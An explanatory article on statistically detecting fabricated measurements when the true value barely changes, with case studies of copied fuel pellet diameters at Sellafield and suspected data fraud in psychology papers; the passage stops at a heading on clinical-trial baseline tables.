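# Detecting fabricated measurements when the true value barely changes

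## Why a steady signal is easy to fake

Inspectors, customers and regulators seldom see a measurement happen. They read the record afterwards, and it is useful only if an instrument produced its numbers. A reading is fabricated, whatever the motive, if a person or program recorded it as a measurement but no measurement produced it. People fabricate readings to save time, hide a fault or meet a limit, and programs do it when they fill gaps in their data with plausible numbers.

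Fabrication is hardest to notice in a steady signal. This is a quantity whose true changes are small compared with either the instrument's noise or the recording step, which is the smallest difference between two values that the record can show. Examples include the diameter of a machined pellet, the clarity of treated water and the temperature of a cold store. Someone inventing a day of wind speeds has to guess how the wind changed, while someone inventing temperatures for a cold store that stays at 4 degrees can just guess 4 degrees.

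An invented value may be more accurate than an honest measurement. Suppose an honest thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 degrees and the true temperature stays constant. A faker who always writes down the true temperature makes no error. If an inspector checks both records against a second thermometer of the same quality, the faker's values typically differ from the check by 0.10 degrees and the honest ones by 0.14, because the honest comparison includes noise from both thermometers. An accuracy check therefore can't expose the faker while the temperature is constant. The faking does harm when the store warms up and the record stays at 4 degrees, and detecting such a change is usually the reason for measuring a steady quantity.

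### Four kinds of fabricated reading

The crudest fabrication is one normal-looking value written over and over. Hospital records of breathing rate come close to this. A machine measures heart rate, but staff are supposed to count breaths by watching the patient for at least half a minute. Badawy, Nguyen and Clark (2017), in *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?*, examined 36,966 stays at six hospitals and found that the day's highest recorded breathing rate was 18 or 20 on 75% of hospital days. Heart rates in the same records followed something like a bell curve. Even among patients about to enter intensive care, recorded breathing rates varied no more than they had on admission. The study had no independent count of breaths, so its conclusion that staff wrote down estimates rests on the shape of the distribution. A later project at one hospital did have such a count. *Improving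 respiratory rate accuracy* reports in its 2019 results that 36% of recorded rates fell within two breaths of a proper measurement, rising to 58% after retraining and the addition of timers.

A replay, in which someone presents genuine earlier readings as current ones, is harder to spot than invented data because its noise came from a real instrument. Staff at the Sellafield nuclear site in England replayed pellet diameters, and an intruder in a control system can replay saved sensor data. The copy has the right average, scatter and sequence, but it can be detected if the original still exists and matches it digit for digit.

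If a faker draws values from a model, a checker has no original data to match them against. The model can be as simple as a spreadsheet's random-number function with a chosen average and spread. Whether the values pass as genuine depends on how closely they resemble real measurement noise, and most of the mathematics below concerns this case.

A nudged reading starts from a real measurement, which someone then moves into the permitted range. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, which invited this kind of fabrication. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent teams to repeat the measurements. Under the existing system, 29% of audit reports falsely put a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false values sat just beneath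 it. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers found that 59% did. Some of the false values probably had no real measurement behind them, so one false record can mix nudged readings with invented ones. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the sampling and travel for a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000.

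### Detection as a choice between two distributions

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, treat detection as a test of two hypotheses, that the readings come from an undisturbed system or that they come from one under attack. The paper is about industrial control over a network, but the same approach suits a cold store's logbook, where honest readings follow one probability distribution and fabricated readings follow another. The overseer, meaning whoever relies on the record, must decide from the values which distribution produced them.

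A test's false alarm rate is the share of honest records it flags, and its miss rate is the share of fabricated records it passes. A test can bring the first to zero by flagging nothing or the second to zero by flagging everything, so a claim about one rate means little without the other.

The best test compares how probable each reading is under the genuine and faked distributions. Suppose the thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 0.10 degrees, and a faker draws values with the right average but a standard deviation of 0.08. A reading exactly at the average is 1.25 times as probable from the faker as from the thermometer, while one 0.20 degrees away is about 2.5 times as probable from the thermometer. Multiplying these ratios over the whole record gives the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, no test does better than comparing this ratio with a threshold,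 assuming that the readings are independent and the overseer knows both distributions.

It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. The average of the logarithm over the faker's readings is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how much evidence one fabricated reading gives against honesty. For two normal distributions with the same average,

D = (r − 1 − ln r) / 2,

where r is the fabricated variance divided by the honest variance (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). In the example r is 0.64 and D is about 0.043. A perfect imitation has r = 1 and D = 0.

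The divergence D determines roughly how many readings the overseer needs to detect a faker. According to Stein's lemma, as stated in *Applications of Information Theory* (2016), D is the fastest exponential rate at which one error rate can fall when the other is held fixed. If the overseer fixes the miss rate, the false alarm rate after n readings falls roughly as e^(−nD). Reducing it to 1 in 1,000 takes about ln(1000)/D readings, or 6.9/D. For the faker with a spread of 0.08, that is about 160 readings.

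This figure is only a guide, because results for infinitely long records offer no concrete guarantee for finite ones (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024, *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*). In this example, we can calculate the requirement directly for a variance check, which tests whether readings scatter as genuine ones would. An overseer who tolerates a 10% miss rate needs about 205 readings, and one who tolerates 50% needs about 110.

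| Faker's standard deviation (honest: 0.10) | D per reading | Readings by ln(1000)/D | Readings for a variance check with 10% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.318 | 22 | 25 |
| 0.08 | 0.043 | 160 | 205 |
| 0.095 | 0.0025 | 2,700 | 3,700 |

When a faker's estimate of the spread is nearly right, D is close to the square of the relative error in that estimate, so halving the error roughly quadruples the number of readings the overseer needs. At one reading an hour, a logger would take about five months to collect the 3,700 readings in the last row.

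Long before that, the overseer's imprecise knowledge of the honest distribution becomes the bigger obstacle. To tell a standard deviation of 0.095 from 0.10, the overseer must know the honest spread to much better than 5%, and estimating it to within 1% takes about 5,000 trustworthy readings. Thermometers also age, and two of the same model can differ in spread by more than that. When a variance check with a tiny D raises an alarm, a slightly less noisy thermometer often explains it as well as fabrication does.

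Spread is also only part of the evidence. Bai and colleagues prove that, once a model of the system has removed the predictable part of each reading and left a residual, D splits into two terms. One measures how far individual residuals depart from the honest distribution. The other measures how much each residual depends on earlier ones, since honest residuals would be independent. A careless person who fakes readings by avoiding repeated numbers or alternating high and low values can match the honest spread exactly and still be detected through the second term.

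If someone nudges every reading by the same amount b, D equals b² divided by twice the honest variance. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) applies this measure of evidence to small biases in sensor data. By the same rough rule, a shift of 0.02 degrees in the cold store would take about 350 readings to detect, provided the overseer knows the true temperature from another source. If the overseer has only the record, a constant shift is undetectable. Nudging only selected readings does leave a trace, like the pile of values just under the limit in Gujarat.

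### Rounding

We have assumed so far that the record keeps enough digits to show the noise. Many records don't, sometimes by design. *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements* (Phillips, Toman and Estler, 2008) notes that makers of digital calipers usually set the display so that repeated measurements give nearly the same number. An extra digit would make the caliper more accurate, but customers take repeatability as a sign of quality.

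Suppose the cold store's logger rounds to the nearest half degree and the true temperature is exactly 4.0. The noise is now 0.2 of a recording step, a case that Phillips and colleagues also work through. A reading differs from 4.0 only when the noise exceeds 0.25 degrees, which happens about 1.2% of the time. On three days out of four, all 24 hourly readings from an honest thermometer are 4.0. A faker who writes 4.0 twenty-four times produces the same record, so no test on that record can separate the two.

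Longer records still contain a little evidence. Genuine hourly readings would be identical about 550 times in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts, so a constant value starts to look suspicious after 23 days. Detecting fakers who use a model takes roughly 950 readings instead of 160 for a spread of 0.08, and roughly 9,800 instead of 2,700 for a spread of 0.095. With a step of one whole degree, a genuine reading would differ from 4 degrees only about once in 1.7 million, so D is effectively zero and no test on the record alone can work.

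Detection also depends on where the true value happens to fall relative to the rounding steps. If the true temperature is 4.25 degrees, on the boundary between two steps, genuine readings flip between 4.0 and 4.5 about equally often, so ten values are enough to expose a faker who reports a constant. But the proportion is one half whether the spread is 0.10 or 0.08, so the variance check can't distinguish the two spreads, and a faker who chooses between 4.0 and 4.5 by tossing a coin passes.

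Further processing cannot recover the lost evidence. *Converses for Secret Key Agreement and Secure Computing* (2014) states the general rule, called the data-processing inequality, for this kind of test. If the same mapping acts on the data under both hypotheses, the lowest achievable miss rate at a given false alarm rate cannot fall. Rounding is such a mapping, and so is the hourly averaging that many dashboards apply before displaying the data.

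Rounding also makes honest records look fabricated. Kaffashzadeh (2023), in *A data-driven persistence test for robust (probabilistic) quality control*, studied runs of identical values in environmental data. Quality controllers often delete these runs as sensor failures. In January 1980, a station in Fresno, California, recorded carbon monoxide in steps of 1 part per million. Ten days of its data contain 19 runs, the longest with 34 values, and most of them are probably valid. In the same ten days of 2022, when the step was a thousand times smaller, there were three runs of two values each.

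Kaffashzadeh proposes replacing fixed rules, such as flagging any air temperature that moves less than 0.1 degrees in an hour, with a probability for each run of repeated values. The method uses the average, the spread, the correlation between neighbouring values and the recording step to calculate how likely the next genuine value is to fall in the same step as the last. It then multiplies that probability once for every repetition. The correlation matters because slowly changing quantities repeat values far more often than independent noise would. Fog on an autumn morning, for example, can keep the air temperature nearly constant for an hour, and a fixed rule would reject those readings.

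### Base rates

When fabrication is rare, many of the alarms from even a good test can be false. Suppose an overseer monitors 1,000 sensor feeds, ten of which are fabricated. A test that detects 90% of fabricated feeds and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag nine of the ten fabricated feeds and about ten of the 990 honest ones. Anyone who acts on an alarm is therefore slightly more likely to accuse an honest operator than a dishonest one.

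Even if the test caught all ten fabricated feeds, about half of its alarms would still be false. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would leave about one false alarm and nine true ones. The worked example therefore used that rate as its target, which is why it required such long records.

Axelsson made the argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day, of which about 20 belong to real intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate per record must fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expects that people would stop responding to them. Continuous monitoring of sensors has the same problem. If the overseer repeats the 1% test every day on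 fresh data, the honest feeds produce roughly 3,600 false alarms in a year, and nearly every honest operator comes under suspicion at least once.

The 1% base rate is a guess. In Gujarat, false readings were common enough that an alarm would usually have been right, but the rate may be far below 1% among cold-store operators who have nothing to gain from lying. An overseer who doesn't know the base rate can't tell how likely an alarm is to be right, even if the test's two error rates have been measured well.

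### Finer data or evidence of origin

Finer data, such as the instrument's log before rounding or samples taken every second instead of every hour, can make fabrication easier to detect. In the cold store, the unrounded log reveals a constant within a few readings and cuts the number needed to detect the 0.08 faker from about 950 back to 160. This works only if the instrument kept the extra digits and the faker did not invent them. A faker who can generate convincing noise to one decimal place can often do so to three. Bai and colleagues prove that no detector beats a random guess when real and fabricated readings have identical distributions, so finer resolution cannot help in that case.

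The other approach is to use provenance, meaning evidence of which device or process produced a value, when, and what happened to it afterwards. Statistical tests examine only the numbers, so they can't distinguish two identical readings of 4.0 degrees, but provenance can if only one carries a thermometer's digital signature. A physical watermark, a small secret disturbance that honest readings must reflect, also ties a reading to its origin. Work on AI-generated media makes the same distinction. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), as the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises it, covers both searching for data about a file's origin and searching for other characteristics that show a file is synthetic.

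Independent re-measurement exposed the auditors in Gujarat because the values they reported were far from the truth. It would not catch someone who copied an earlier value that had not changed, because the recheck would agree with the false record. Duflo and colleagues also used rechecks as a deterrent. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a fifth of their readings, and false reports of compliance fell by 80%. They introduced these changes together, so the effect of the rechecks alone is unknown.

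Provenance methods such as signatures and watermarks have to be in place when the instrument takes the reading, so they can't verify old records that lack them. Investigators can still run a statistical test, such as a variance check, on a thirty-year-old logbook, as long as someone kept the digits.

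## Copied fuel pellet measurements at Sellafield

Workers at Sellafield measured the diameters of nuclear fuel pellets for a Japanese customer. In 1999 their employer, the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), discovered that some of them had copied earlier measurements instead of making new ones. Investigators could test the records because the spreadsheets survived.

BNFL made the pellets at a pilot plant, the MOX Demonstration Facility. MOX (mixed oxide) fuel combines plutonium and uranium. Kansai Electric, an Osaka utility, ordered the fuel through Mitsubishi Heavy Industries for reactors 3 and 4 of its Takahama power station. Kansai Electric's *海外ＭＯＸ燃料調達に関する品質保証活動の改善状況について* (2003), a report on how the utility reformed its buying of foreign fuel, gives the clearest description of the measuring work. It reports that 31 of 392 lots were falsified, 28 for Takahama 3 and three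 for Takahama 4. A lot is about 3,000 pellets made from the same powder by the same process.

### An automatic check and a manual one

After the pellets were ground, a laser micrometer took three readings of every pellet's diameter, based on the width of its shadow, and a gate ejected any pellet with a reading outside the permitted range. Kansai Electric's fuel had to be within 12.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of the target diameter, and BNFL put the laser's accuracy at 2 micrometres either way. Green Action's *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) quotes both figures from the official investigation by Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. Green Action, a Japanese group, wrote the critique with Greenpeace, and both were campaigning against the use of this fuel.

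According to the inspectorate, a pellet whose diameter is too large will not fit into its metal tube. One that is too small can move about and may cause the tube to collapse and crack, which releases radioactive products.

Two workers then remeasured 200 pellets from each lot with a laser of the same performance. Inside a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, an inspector picked up each pellet with a tweezer-like tool and positioned it by hand for three readings. The inspector read the numbers aloud, and an operator checked them against the display and typed them into a PC. Each lot required 600 readings and about two hours of monotonous work. Anyone could open and change the file, and managers did not watch the work.

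According to Kansai Electric, workers copied readings from one lot to another, copied one pellet's three readings to other pellets in the same lot, or copied one reading of a pellet to its other two positions. Kansai Electric attributes the copying partly to a mistaken belief that the manual check was a waste of effort because the machine had already measured every pellet. BNFL's own instructions encouraged this belief. They called the automatic measurement the "total pellet inspection" and the manual one an "additional inspection", according to Kansai Electric's interim report of March 2000, which Green Action quotes in translation.

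Mitsubishi had noticed the lack of automation in 1995. BNFL replied that plutonium contamination ruled out running the necessary cables through the glove boxes, and workers continued to type in the measurements.

### Discovery and denial

BNFL discovered the falsification on 20 August 1999 and reported it to the inspectorate on 10 September, according to The Japan Times' *Chronology of MOX falsification* (2000). The Independent, a British newspaper, had already learned of it and questioned the company the same day. BNFL first estimated that workers had falsified the data for 11 lots. The Independent reported that BNFL's internal investigation raised the number to 22 within about a week.

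During that investigation, someone put screws and other objects into two fuel rods. Kansai Electric says workers did this to disrupt the inquiry. BNFL rejected both rods at inspection but waited five months to tell its customers that the act was deliberate.

BNFL insisted at first that the problem affected only fuel still at Sellafield. The Takahama 4 fuel was already on a ship to Japan. Hidiyuki Koyama, a professor at Osaka Prefectural University, examined the data for that fuel for anti-nuclear campaigners. *BNFL in new row over plutonium shipment* (Boggan, 1999) reported his finding that 68 of the 200 pellets in lot P824 had exactly the same measurements as the same-numbered pellets in the previous lot. BNFL answered that Kansai Electric and the Japanese authorities had accepted its figures.

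Kansai Electric kept denying that the delivered fuel was affected. On 8 November the inspectorate wrote to the Japanese Embassy in London that some of the fuel's data were suspect (Greenpeace, *BNFL faces collapse as Japanese refuse to accept plutonium fuel*). Kansai Electric conceded this in December, and its officials apologised to about 40 activists at a meeting (The Japan Times, *Kepco may cut off MOX supplier*, 1999). The utility later said it had missed the copying because its nuclear fuel staff had no training in quality control and could not recognise falsified data.

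### How many matches chance produces

Genuine records also contain matches, because two pellets can easily have the same diameter to the nearest micrometre. Koyama's 68 matches are evidence of copying only if they exceed the number that genuine measurements would produce.

Suppose that readings in two lots are independent and follow normal distributions with the same average and the same standard deviation s. The difference between one reading from each lot is then also normal, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s√2, and the height of its curve at zero is 1/(2s√π). Two readings usually produce the same recorded value when they differ by less than about half a recording step, q, in either direction. Multiplying the height of the curve by the width of that band gives

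chance of a match ≈ q / (2s√π).

Boggan's article does not give the recording step or the spread, and does not specify whether a match meant that one reading agreed or all three did. Greenpeace and Green Action asked the inspectorate for the full data, but it replied that the law under which it had obtained them did not allow their release. The numbers below are therefore illustrative.

With a step of 1 micrometre and a spread of 4 micrometres, the chance of a match is about 7%, which gives 14 matches in 200 pellets. The count would normally vary by about four either way, so 68 matches would be overwhelming evidence of copying. With a spread of 1 micrometre, the formula predicts 56 matches. It gives slightly too high a figure when the spread is as small as the step, and an exact calculation gives 54. At that spread, honestly measured lots would produce 68 or more matches about 2% of the time.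 The Takahama 4 fuel comprised 204 lots, so someone who compared each lot with the one before it would expect about four pairs to have that many matches even if nobody had copied any measurements.

| Spread of readings, with a step of 1 micrometre | Chance matches in 200, comparing one reading per pellet | Chance matches in 200, comparing all three readings, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 micrometres | 14 | 0.07 |
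| 2 micrometres | 28 | 0.5 |
| 1 micrometre | 54 | 4 |

If Koyama required all three readings to agree, the finding is much stronger. The last column somewhat understates the number of chance matches, because three readings of the same pellet share its true diameter and so tend to agree. But chance could produce 68 triple matches only if readings of a single pellet hardly differed.

Several facts suggest that the real spread was well above 1 micrometre. The German inspection body TÜV reported that BNFL had to reject many pellets when its German customer allowed 10 micrometres either way, and that the customer then relaxed the limit to 13. If pellets were centred on the target, practically none would miss it by more than 10 micrometres with a spread of 1, but about one in 22 would with a spread of 5. Kansai Electric's interim report says that Mitsubishi had found the plant unable to keep the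 variation in diameter small enough. In the automatic data for one Takahama 4 lot, Green Action found pellets whose two outer readings differed by as much as 10 micrometres.

This evidence is indirect because the rejection rate reflects variation over a whole production run, and neighbouring lots may have resembled each other more closely. Still, chance alone would produce 68 single-reading matches only if the spread were about three-quarters of the recording step. With a spread of 4 micrometres, the step would have to be about 5 micrometres, which would be a strange choice for an instrument accurate to 2. P824 therefore looks copied. Kansai Electric's final count of three falsified lots for Takahama 4 does not include the lot numbers.

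Assuming the two lots have equal averages favours the accused. If the averages differed by one standard deviation, about 22% fewer matches would be expected by chance, so the same 68 matches would be more suspicious.

BNFL offered a different defence after the number of suspect lots in the delivered fuel reached three. Its spokesman Alan Hughes told edie, an environmental news service, that the data sheets for these lots contained duplicates but "a lot less often than the data we know to be falsified". The number of duplicates should be compared with the number expected by chance, not with the number in the worst sheets, because a worker can copy only part of a sheet. With a spread of 4 micrometres and a step of 1, a sheet with 68 matches would contain about 58 copied pellets and ten chance matches.

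### A block pasted in a different place

Anyone with both data sheets can estimate the number of chance matches without knowing the step or the spread. They slide one sheet down a row, so that pellet 1 lines up with pellet 2 of the other lot, and count the matches again. Repeating this for many shifts shows how often honest readings agree. If the other shifts give around 14 matches, 68 at the original alignment means that someone copied. If they give between 45 and 65, 68 is little evidence of copying. The method assumes only that readings don't drift up or down through a lot, which plotting them in order would show.

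Sliding one spreadsheet against the other also finds copies that a row-by-row comparison misses. The inspectorate asked the medical statistics unit of its parent body, the Health and Safety Executive, how to analyse the data, and examined all 392 lots. The analysis missed lot P814, which BNFL admitted in December 1999 had been falsified. Green Action quotes the inspectorate as explaining that the worker had copied "a large section of one spreadsheet to a different location in the other", which the protocol could not detect.

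Suppose a worker copies the measurements of 100 pellets from an earlier lot and pastes them 20 rows lower. With the illustrative spread of 4 micrometres, comparing corresponding rows still gives about 14 matches, as it would for genuine measurements. Shifting one sheet by 20 rows to line up the copies leaves 180 pairs to compare. All 100 copied pairs match, and about six of the other 80 match by chance.

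A complete search would compare every lot with every other lot at every possible shift. For 392 lots of 200 pellets, that is about three billion comparisons of single readings, which a modern computer can do quickly. Many readings will match by coincidence, so the search should look for long unbroken runs of matches. With a spread of 4 micrometres, a run of 11 matching pellets would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 searches of the entire archive. With a spread of 1 micrometre, a run of 22 would meet the same standard. A worker who pastes a large section to save time leaves a much longer run.

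The inspectorate maintained that P814 did not invalidate its analysis or conclusions. That is true for copies pasted into the same rows, but the analysis could not detect shifted copies, so its failure to flag the other lots was no evidence that they contained none. The inspectorate acknowledged that workers could have fabricated data in other ways, and it left BNFL to look for these. Green Action argued that the work needed forensic statisticians, who are used to deliberately altered data.

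Copying within a lot is harder to detect because a few isolated copies would be hard to tell from pairs that match by chance. Two hundred pellets form 19,900 pairs. Even if the readings were independent, about seven of those pairs would share all three readings by chance with a spread of 4 micrometres, and about 400 would with a spread of 1 micrometre.

In the third method, a worker copied one reading to the pellet's other two positions, so all three readings were identical. Three genuine readings can also match. This would happen in about 17 pellets in 200 if readings of a single pellet scatter by 1 micrometre, and in four or five if they scatter by 2 micrometres. The automatic record also held three readings per pellet, so investigators could have used it to estimate how often genuine readings match.

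All of these tests require exact copies. A worker who randomly added or subtracted a micrometre would break up most of the runs, but the copied readings would still rise and fall with the originals. With a spread of 4 micrometres, changing each value by −1, 0 or +1 at random leaves a correlation of about 0.98 with the original list, while two honestly measured lists of 200 readings would seldom show a correlation beyond 0.15 in either direction. A search for correlated blocks would therefore catch a disguised copy, as long as the original was in the archive.

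### Comparing the sample with the full record

Investigators could also compare the manual data with the automatic check. The machine had already measured every pellet in the lot, and the 200 pellets measured manually were supposed to be a random sample of that lot, so the two sets of readings should have had similar distributions.

With a spread of 4 micrometres, the average of an honest sample of 200 would usually fall within 0.6 micrometres of the full lot's average, and its spread within about 10% of the lot's. If a worker pasted in data from another lot whose average was 1 micrometre higher, the difference would be larger than in all but 1 in 1,000 honest samples. The test doesn't require the data that was copied, so it can also expose invented numbers. But it can't detect copying between lots with nearly the same distribution, which is what a well-controlled factory tries to produce.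 It also wouldn't detect 200 rows copied at random from the lot's own automatic record.

For its interim report of March 2000, Kansai Electric compared the manual and automatic readings and selected 16 lots with especially large differences. According to Green Action, the distributions in some lots differed in overall shape. In others, the manual readings were more widely spread than the automatic ones or had peaks that the automatic data lacked.

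The number 16 is weak evidence of how many lots workers falsified. Any ranking of 392 lots has 16 at the top, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 20 lots even if none were falsified. The type of mismatch is better evidence. Copying the same readings to many pellets would produce extra peaks, and so would nudging readings into the permitted range. Kansai Electric found that when a sampled pellet measured out of range, inspectors turned it 90 degrees to look for a reading within range. These were real measurements, but the inspectors kept only those within range.

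A wider spread could have an innocent cause. In March 2000 BNFL admitted that its automatic laser took all three readings within a 2-millimetre band around the middle of a pellet 13 millimetres long, although the inspectorate had described them as readings at three points along the pellet's length. If the pellets' ends differed in diameter from their middles and the manual readings included the ends, genuine manual readings would have varied more than the laser's. Comparing the spreads is fair only if both instruments measure the same part of the object.

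In *Eight key issues which the NII report on Japanese MOX fuel should have addressed* (2000), Greenpeace claimed that workers had also "squeezed in" readings to meet the specification, and that some patterns had less than a 0.1% chance of arising in honest measurements. It did not say how many patterns its analysts had looked for. Running just one test on each of 392 honestly measured lots would have had about a 32% chance of producing at least one result that rare.

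Kansai Electric had the data to make its comparison months earlier. According to The Japan Times' *MOX OK with Kepco scandal or no* (2000), the company conceded in its interim report that it had trusted BNFL too much and had not done a rigorous check of its own.

### The dispute over fuel safety

The inspectorate published its findings on 18 February 2000. It concluded that "a systematic management failure" had allowed individuals to falsify the records. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, quotes the inspectorate's view that the motive was unknown, but that the tedium of the job, the plant's poor design and the ease of altering the computer records had contributed. The inspectorate also concluded that the fuel was safe, because the automatic system had measured every pellet before the manual check.

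The British government took the same position. The energy minister, Helen Liddell, said in a written answer that the falsification had occurred at a secondary stage of checking (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 May 2000 vol 349 cc131-3W*, 2000). Even Kansai Electric told Nuclear Engineering International that the fuel itself had no problem, and that it had rejected the fuel because BNFL had not followed proper procedures. Fuel with falsified data had spent almost three years in the German reactor Unterweser without causing a safety problem.

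The campaigners' best evidence against this was seven lots that had passed the automatic check and then failed the manual check of a sample. Greenpeace listed them by number. If the automatic check had reliably removed every unsuitable pellet, the manual check should have found almost none. The inspectorate replied that the manual check was of a different kind and could disagree with the automatic one for several reasons. For example, a pellet near the limit could measure just inside it the first time and just outside it the next, since the laser was accurate only to 2 micrometres.

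That reply explains how the failures could be harmless, but it is also an admission that the manual check could reject pellets the machine had accepted. TÜV and Siemens, which had bought BNFL's fuel for the German utility, regarded the automatic measurement as part of production and held that only the quality-control sample could prove that pellets met the specification.

The disclosure about the laser's position weakened the inspectorate's argument more, because its safety case depended on the automatic check and the inspectorate had not known where on the pellet the machine measured. BNFL said the pellets' diameters were so consistent that readings near the ends were unnecessary, and the chief inspector, Lawrence Williams, told a parliamentary committee that the change did not affect safety. The campaigners suspected BNFL had moved the readings because its pellets were misshapen at the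 ends.

The seven failures suggest roughly how much the copying could have concealed. They amount to 1.8% of all 392 lots, or 3.4% if all seven came from the 204 lots for Takahama 4. If the 31 falsified lots were otherwise like the rest, at most about one would have failed an honest manual check. That estimate is too low if workers copied data specifically when pellets looked bad. Kansai Electric attributed the copying to boredom and the belief that the check was pointless, while Green Action argued that the underlying motive was the plant's inability to make pellets to specification. Copying whole sheets fits Kansai Electric's explanation, turning pellets to find a better reading fits Green Action's, and both may have happened at the plant.

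A later paper, *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* (2013), describes some of the pellets shipped to Japan as having unknown mass and quality. This overstates the uncertainty about diameter, because automatic readings existed for every pellet, though only for its middle. The evidence suggests that the risk from the diameters of the Takahama fuel was small, but the manual record could no longer help confirm this.

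### Consequences and repairs

BNFL dismissed five workers, and its chief executive, John Taylor, resigned. The government postponed a plan to sell part of the company. PreussenElektra, the owner of Unterweser, shut down the reactor under pressure from regulators, and Japan banned further imports of BNFL's MOX fuel.

Kansai Electric suspended new business with BNFL in January 2000 and lifted the suspension in July, when BNFL agreed to take back the Takahama 4 fuel (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 July 2000 vol 353 c473W*, 2000). The fuel returned to Britain in 2002 and was stored at Sellafield. World Nuclear News' *Rejected MOX to be reprocessed* later reported a plan to reprocess it in France.

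The inspectorate told BNFL to send the sample readings directly from the laser to the computer, which removes the typing step where the copying took place. Kansai Electric also decided to require that access to quality data be restricted, that its main contractor check the data statistically, and that its own employees be present throughout production.

Green Action pointed out that diameter was only one of 15 quality checks on the pellets, and that workers would still type in the results of the other 14. It also doubted that automatic recording would be enough. The company Cogema had automated its sample measurements at Cadarache in France, and German regulators were already investigating false data that a software error had left in the computer there.

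## Standard deviations that agree too well in published experiments

The Sellafield investigators had complete data sheets, but readers of a psychology paper usually get only a table of each group's average and standard deviation. *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) describes two cases in which such tables were enough to raise a strong suspicion of fabrication. Standard deviations from real samples vary by chance, so even a faker who gets the spread right on average can be detected if the reported standard deviations are too similar.

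### How much a standard deviation varies

If n independent readings come from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the standard deviation calculated from them typically misses s by about

s / √(2(n − 1)).

A standard deviation s calculated from 15 readings has a standard error of about s/√28, or 19% of s. If the true standard deviation is 25, three groups of 15 real readings might have calculated values of 21, 24 and 30. A faker who thinks of the spread as a fixed property of what is being measured may give every group nearly the same standard deviation.

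In 2011 the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues published experiments on whether people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, three groups of 15 people stood on a theatre stage, in the orchestra pit or at ordinary height, then poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The group averages ranged from 40 to 86 grams, but the standard deviations were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 grams. Those three standard deviations have a scatter of 0.54 grams, while the formula predicts about 4.7 grams.

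Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, giving all three groups the same true standard deviation. This assumption favours the accused, because the true values would probably differ between real groups. Only 1.3% of the simulations produced standard deviations as close to each other as the published ones.

With three groups, a short formula gives nearly the same answer. The chance of scatter this small is about 1 − e^(−R²), where R is the observed scatter divided by the expected scatter.

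| Experiment | R | Chance by the formula | Chance in Simonsohn's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a task | 0.238 | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Hot sauce | 0.117 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Fish in a computer game | 0.167 | 2.8% | 2.6% |

None of these results would justify an accusation by itself. But when Simonsohn simulated all three experiments together, only 15 of 100,000 simulations had an average R as low as the real paper's.

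Simonsohn had chosen this test because the numbers looked odd, so he repeated it on other papers. In a 2003 paper by Sanna and colleagues, the probability of the standard deviations agreeing so closely by chance was less than 1 in 58 billion. Across Sanna's papers, all 17 comparisons of two or three groups had an R of 0.25 or less. Only four of 39 comparisons from other authors did, which is consistent with honest data, where R should be that low about 6% of the time with three groups and 20% with two.

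The same check works for a cold store whose log records temperatures to hundredths of a degree. If the noise is normal and independent, the standard deviation of 24 hourly readings should vary by about 15% from day to day. Suppose someone fabricates readings with the right spread on average, but their daily standard deviations vary by only 5%. Ten days of real readings would agree that closely less than once in 1,000 times. The 15% depends only on the number of readings, so the overseer doesn't need to know the thermometer's true spread. Needing to know it was the main obstacle for the simple variance check.

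### What the raw data added

Simonsohn asked Sanna's team for the raw data and confirmed that the published table contained no reporting errors. He then drew the recorded values at random into simulated groups, which preserved any oddities in their distribution. The simulated groups' standard deviations agreed as closely as the published ones about once in 9,000 attempts. The ranges in the real data were also too similar, since extreme values normally vary a great deal between small samples. In the three experiments, the gaps between the largest and smallest values were 10, 10 and 10; 76, 76 and 74; and 28, 26 and 28.

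In the other case, the averages agreed too closely. Dirk Smeesters and a colleague gave 169 people a quiz of 20 questions, after giving them instructions in folders of different colours. They predicted high scores in six groups and low scores in the other six. The six high averages all lay between 11.43 and 12.07. With about 14 people per group and a standard deviation near 2.8, averages from real data would vary by about 2.8/√14, or 0.75, but these six varied by only 0.23. Just 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages as similar as those in the paper.

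The raw scores also had unusually few repeats. In nine of the 12 groups the most common score appeared three times, and in the others it appeared twice. Random draws from the same scores produced so few repeats only 21 times in 100,000. People who invent random numbers tend to avoid repetition, so the lack of repeats is consistent with fabrication. In the simulations, it was almost unrelated to the similarity of the standard deviations, and no simulation had both anomalies.

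In another Smeesters study, participants said how much they would pay for two nearly identical T-shirts. People who offer more for one should offer more for the other, but the correlation in the data was −0.67. When Simonsohn ran the study again, the correlation was 0.80. Someone who invents two columns separately can make each look realistic but fail to reproduce the relationship between them.

Smeesters told a university committee that he might have marked two quiz questions wrongly. Simonsohn replied that marking errors add noise, but these data had too little. Both researchers whose data Simonsohn had questioned resigned after their universities investigated. Simonsohn called the cases fraud in his draft, but "suspected fraud" in the abstract of *Just Post It* as published in *Psychological Science*.

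### Baseline tables in clinical trials

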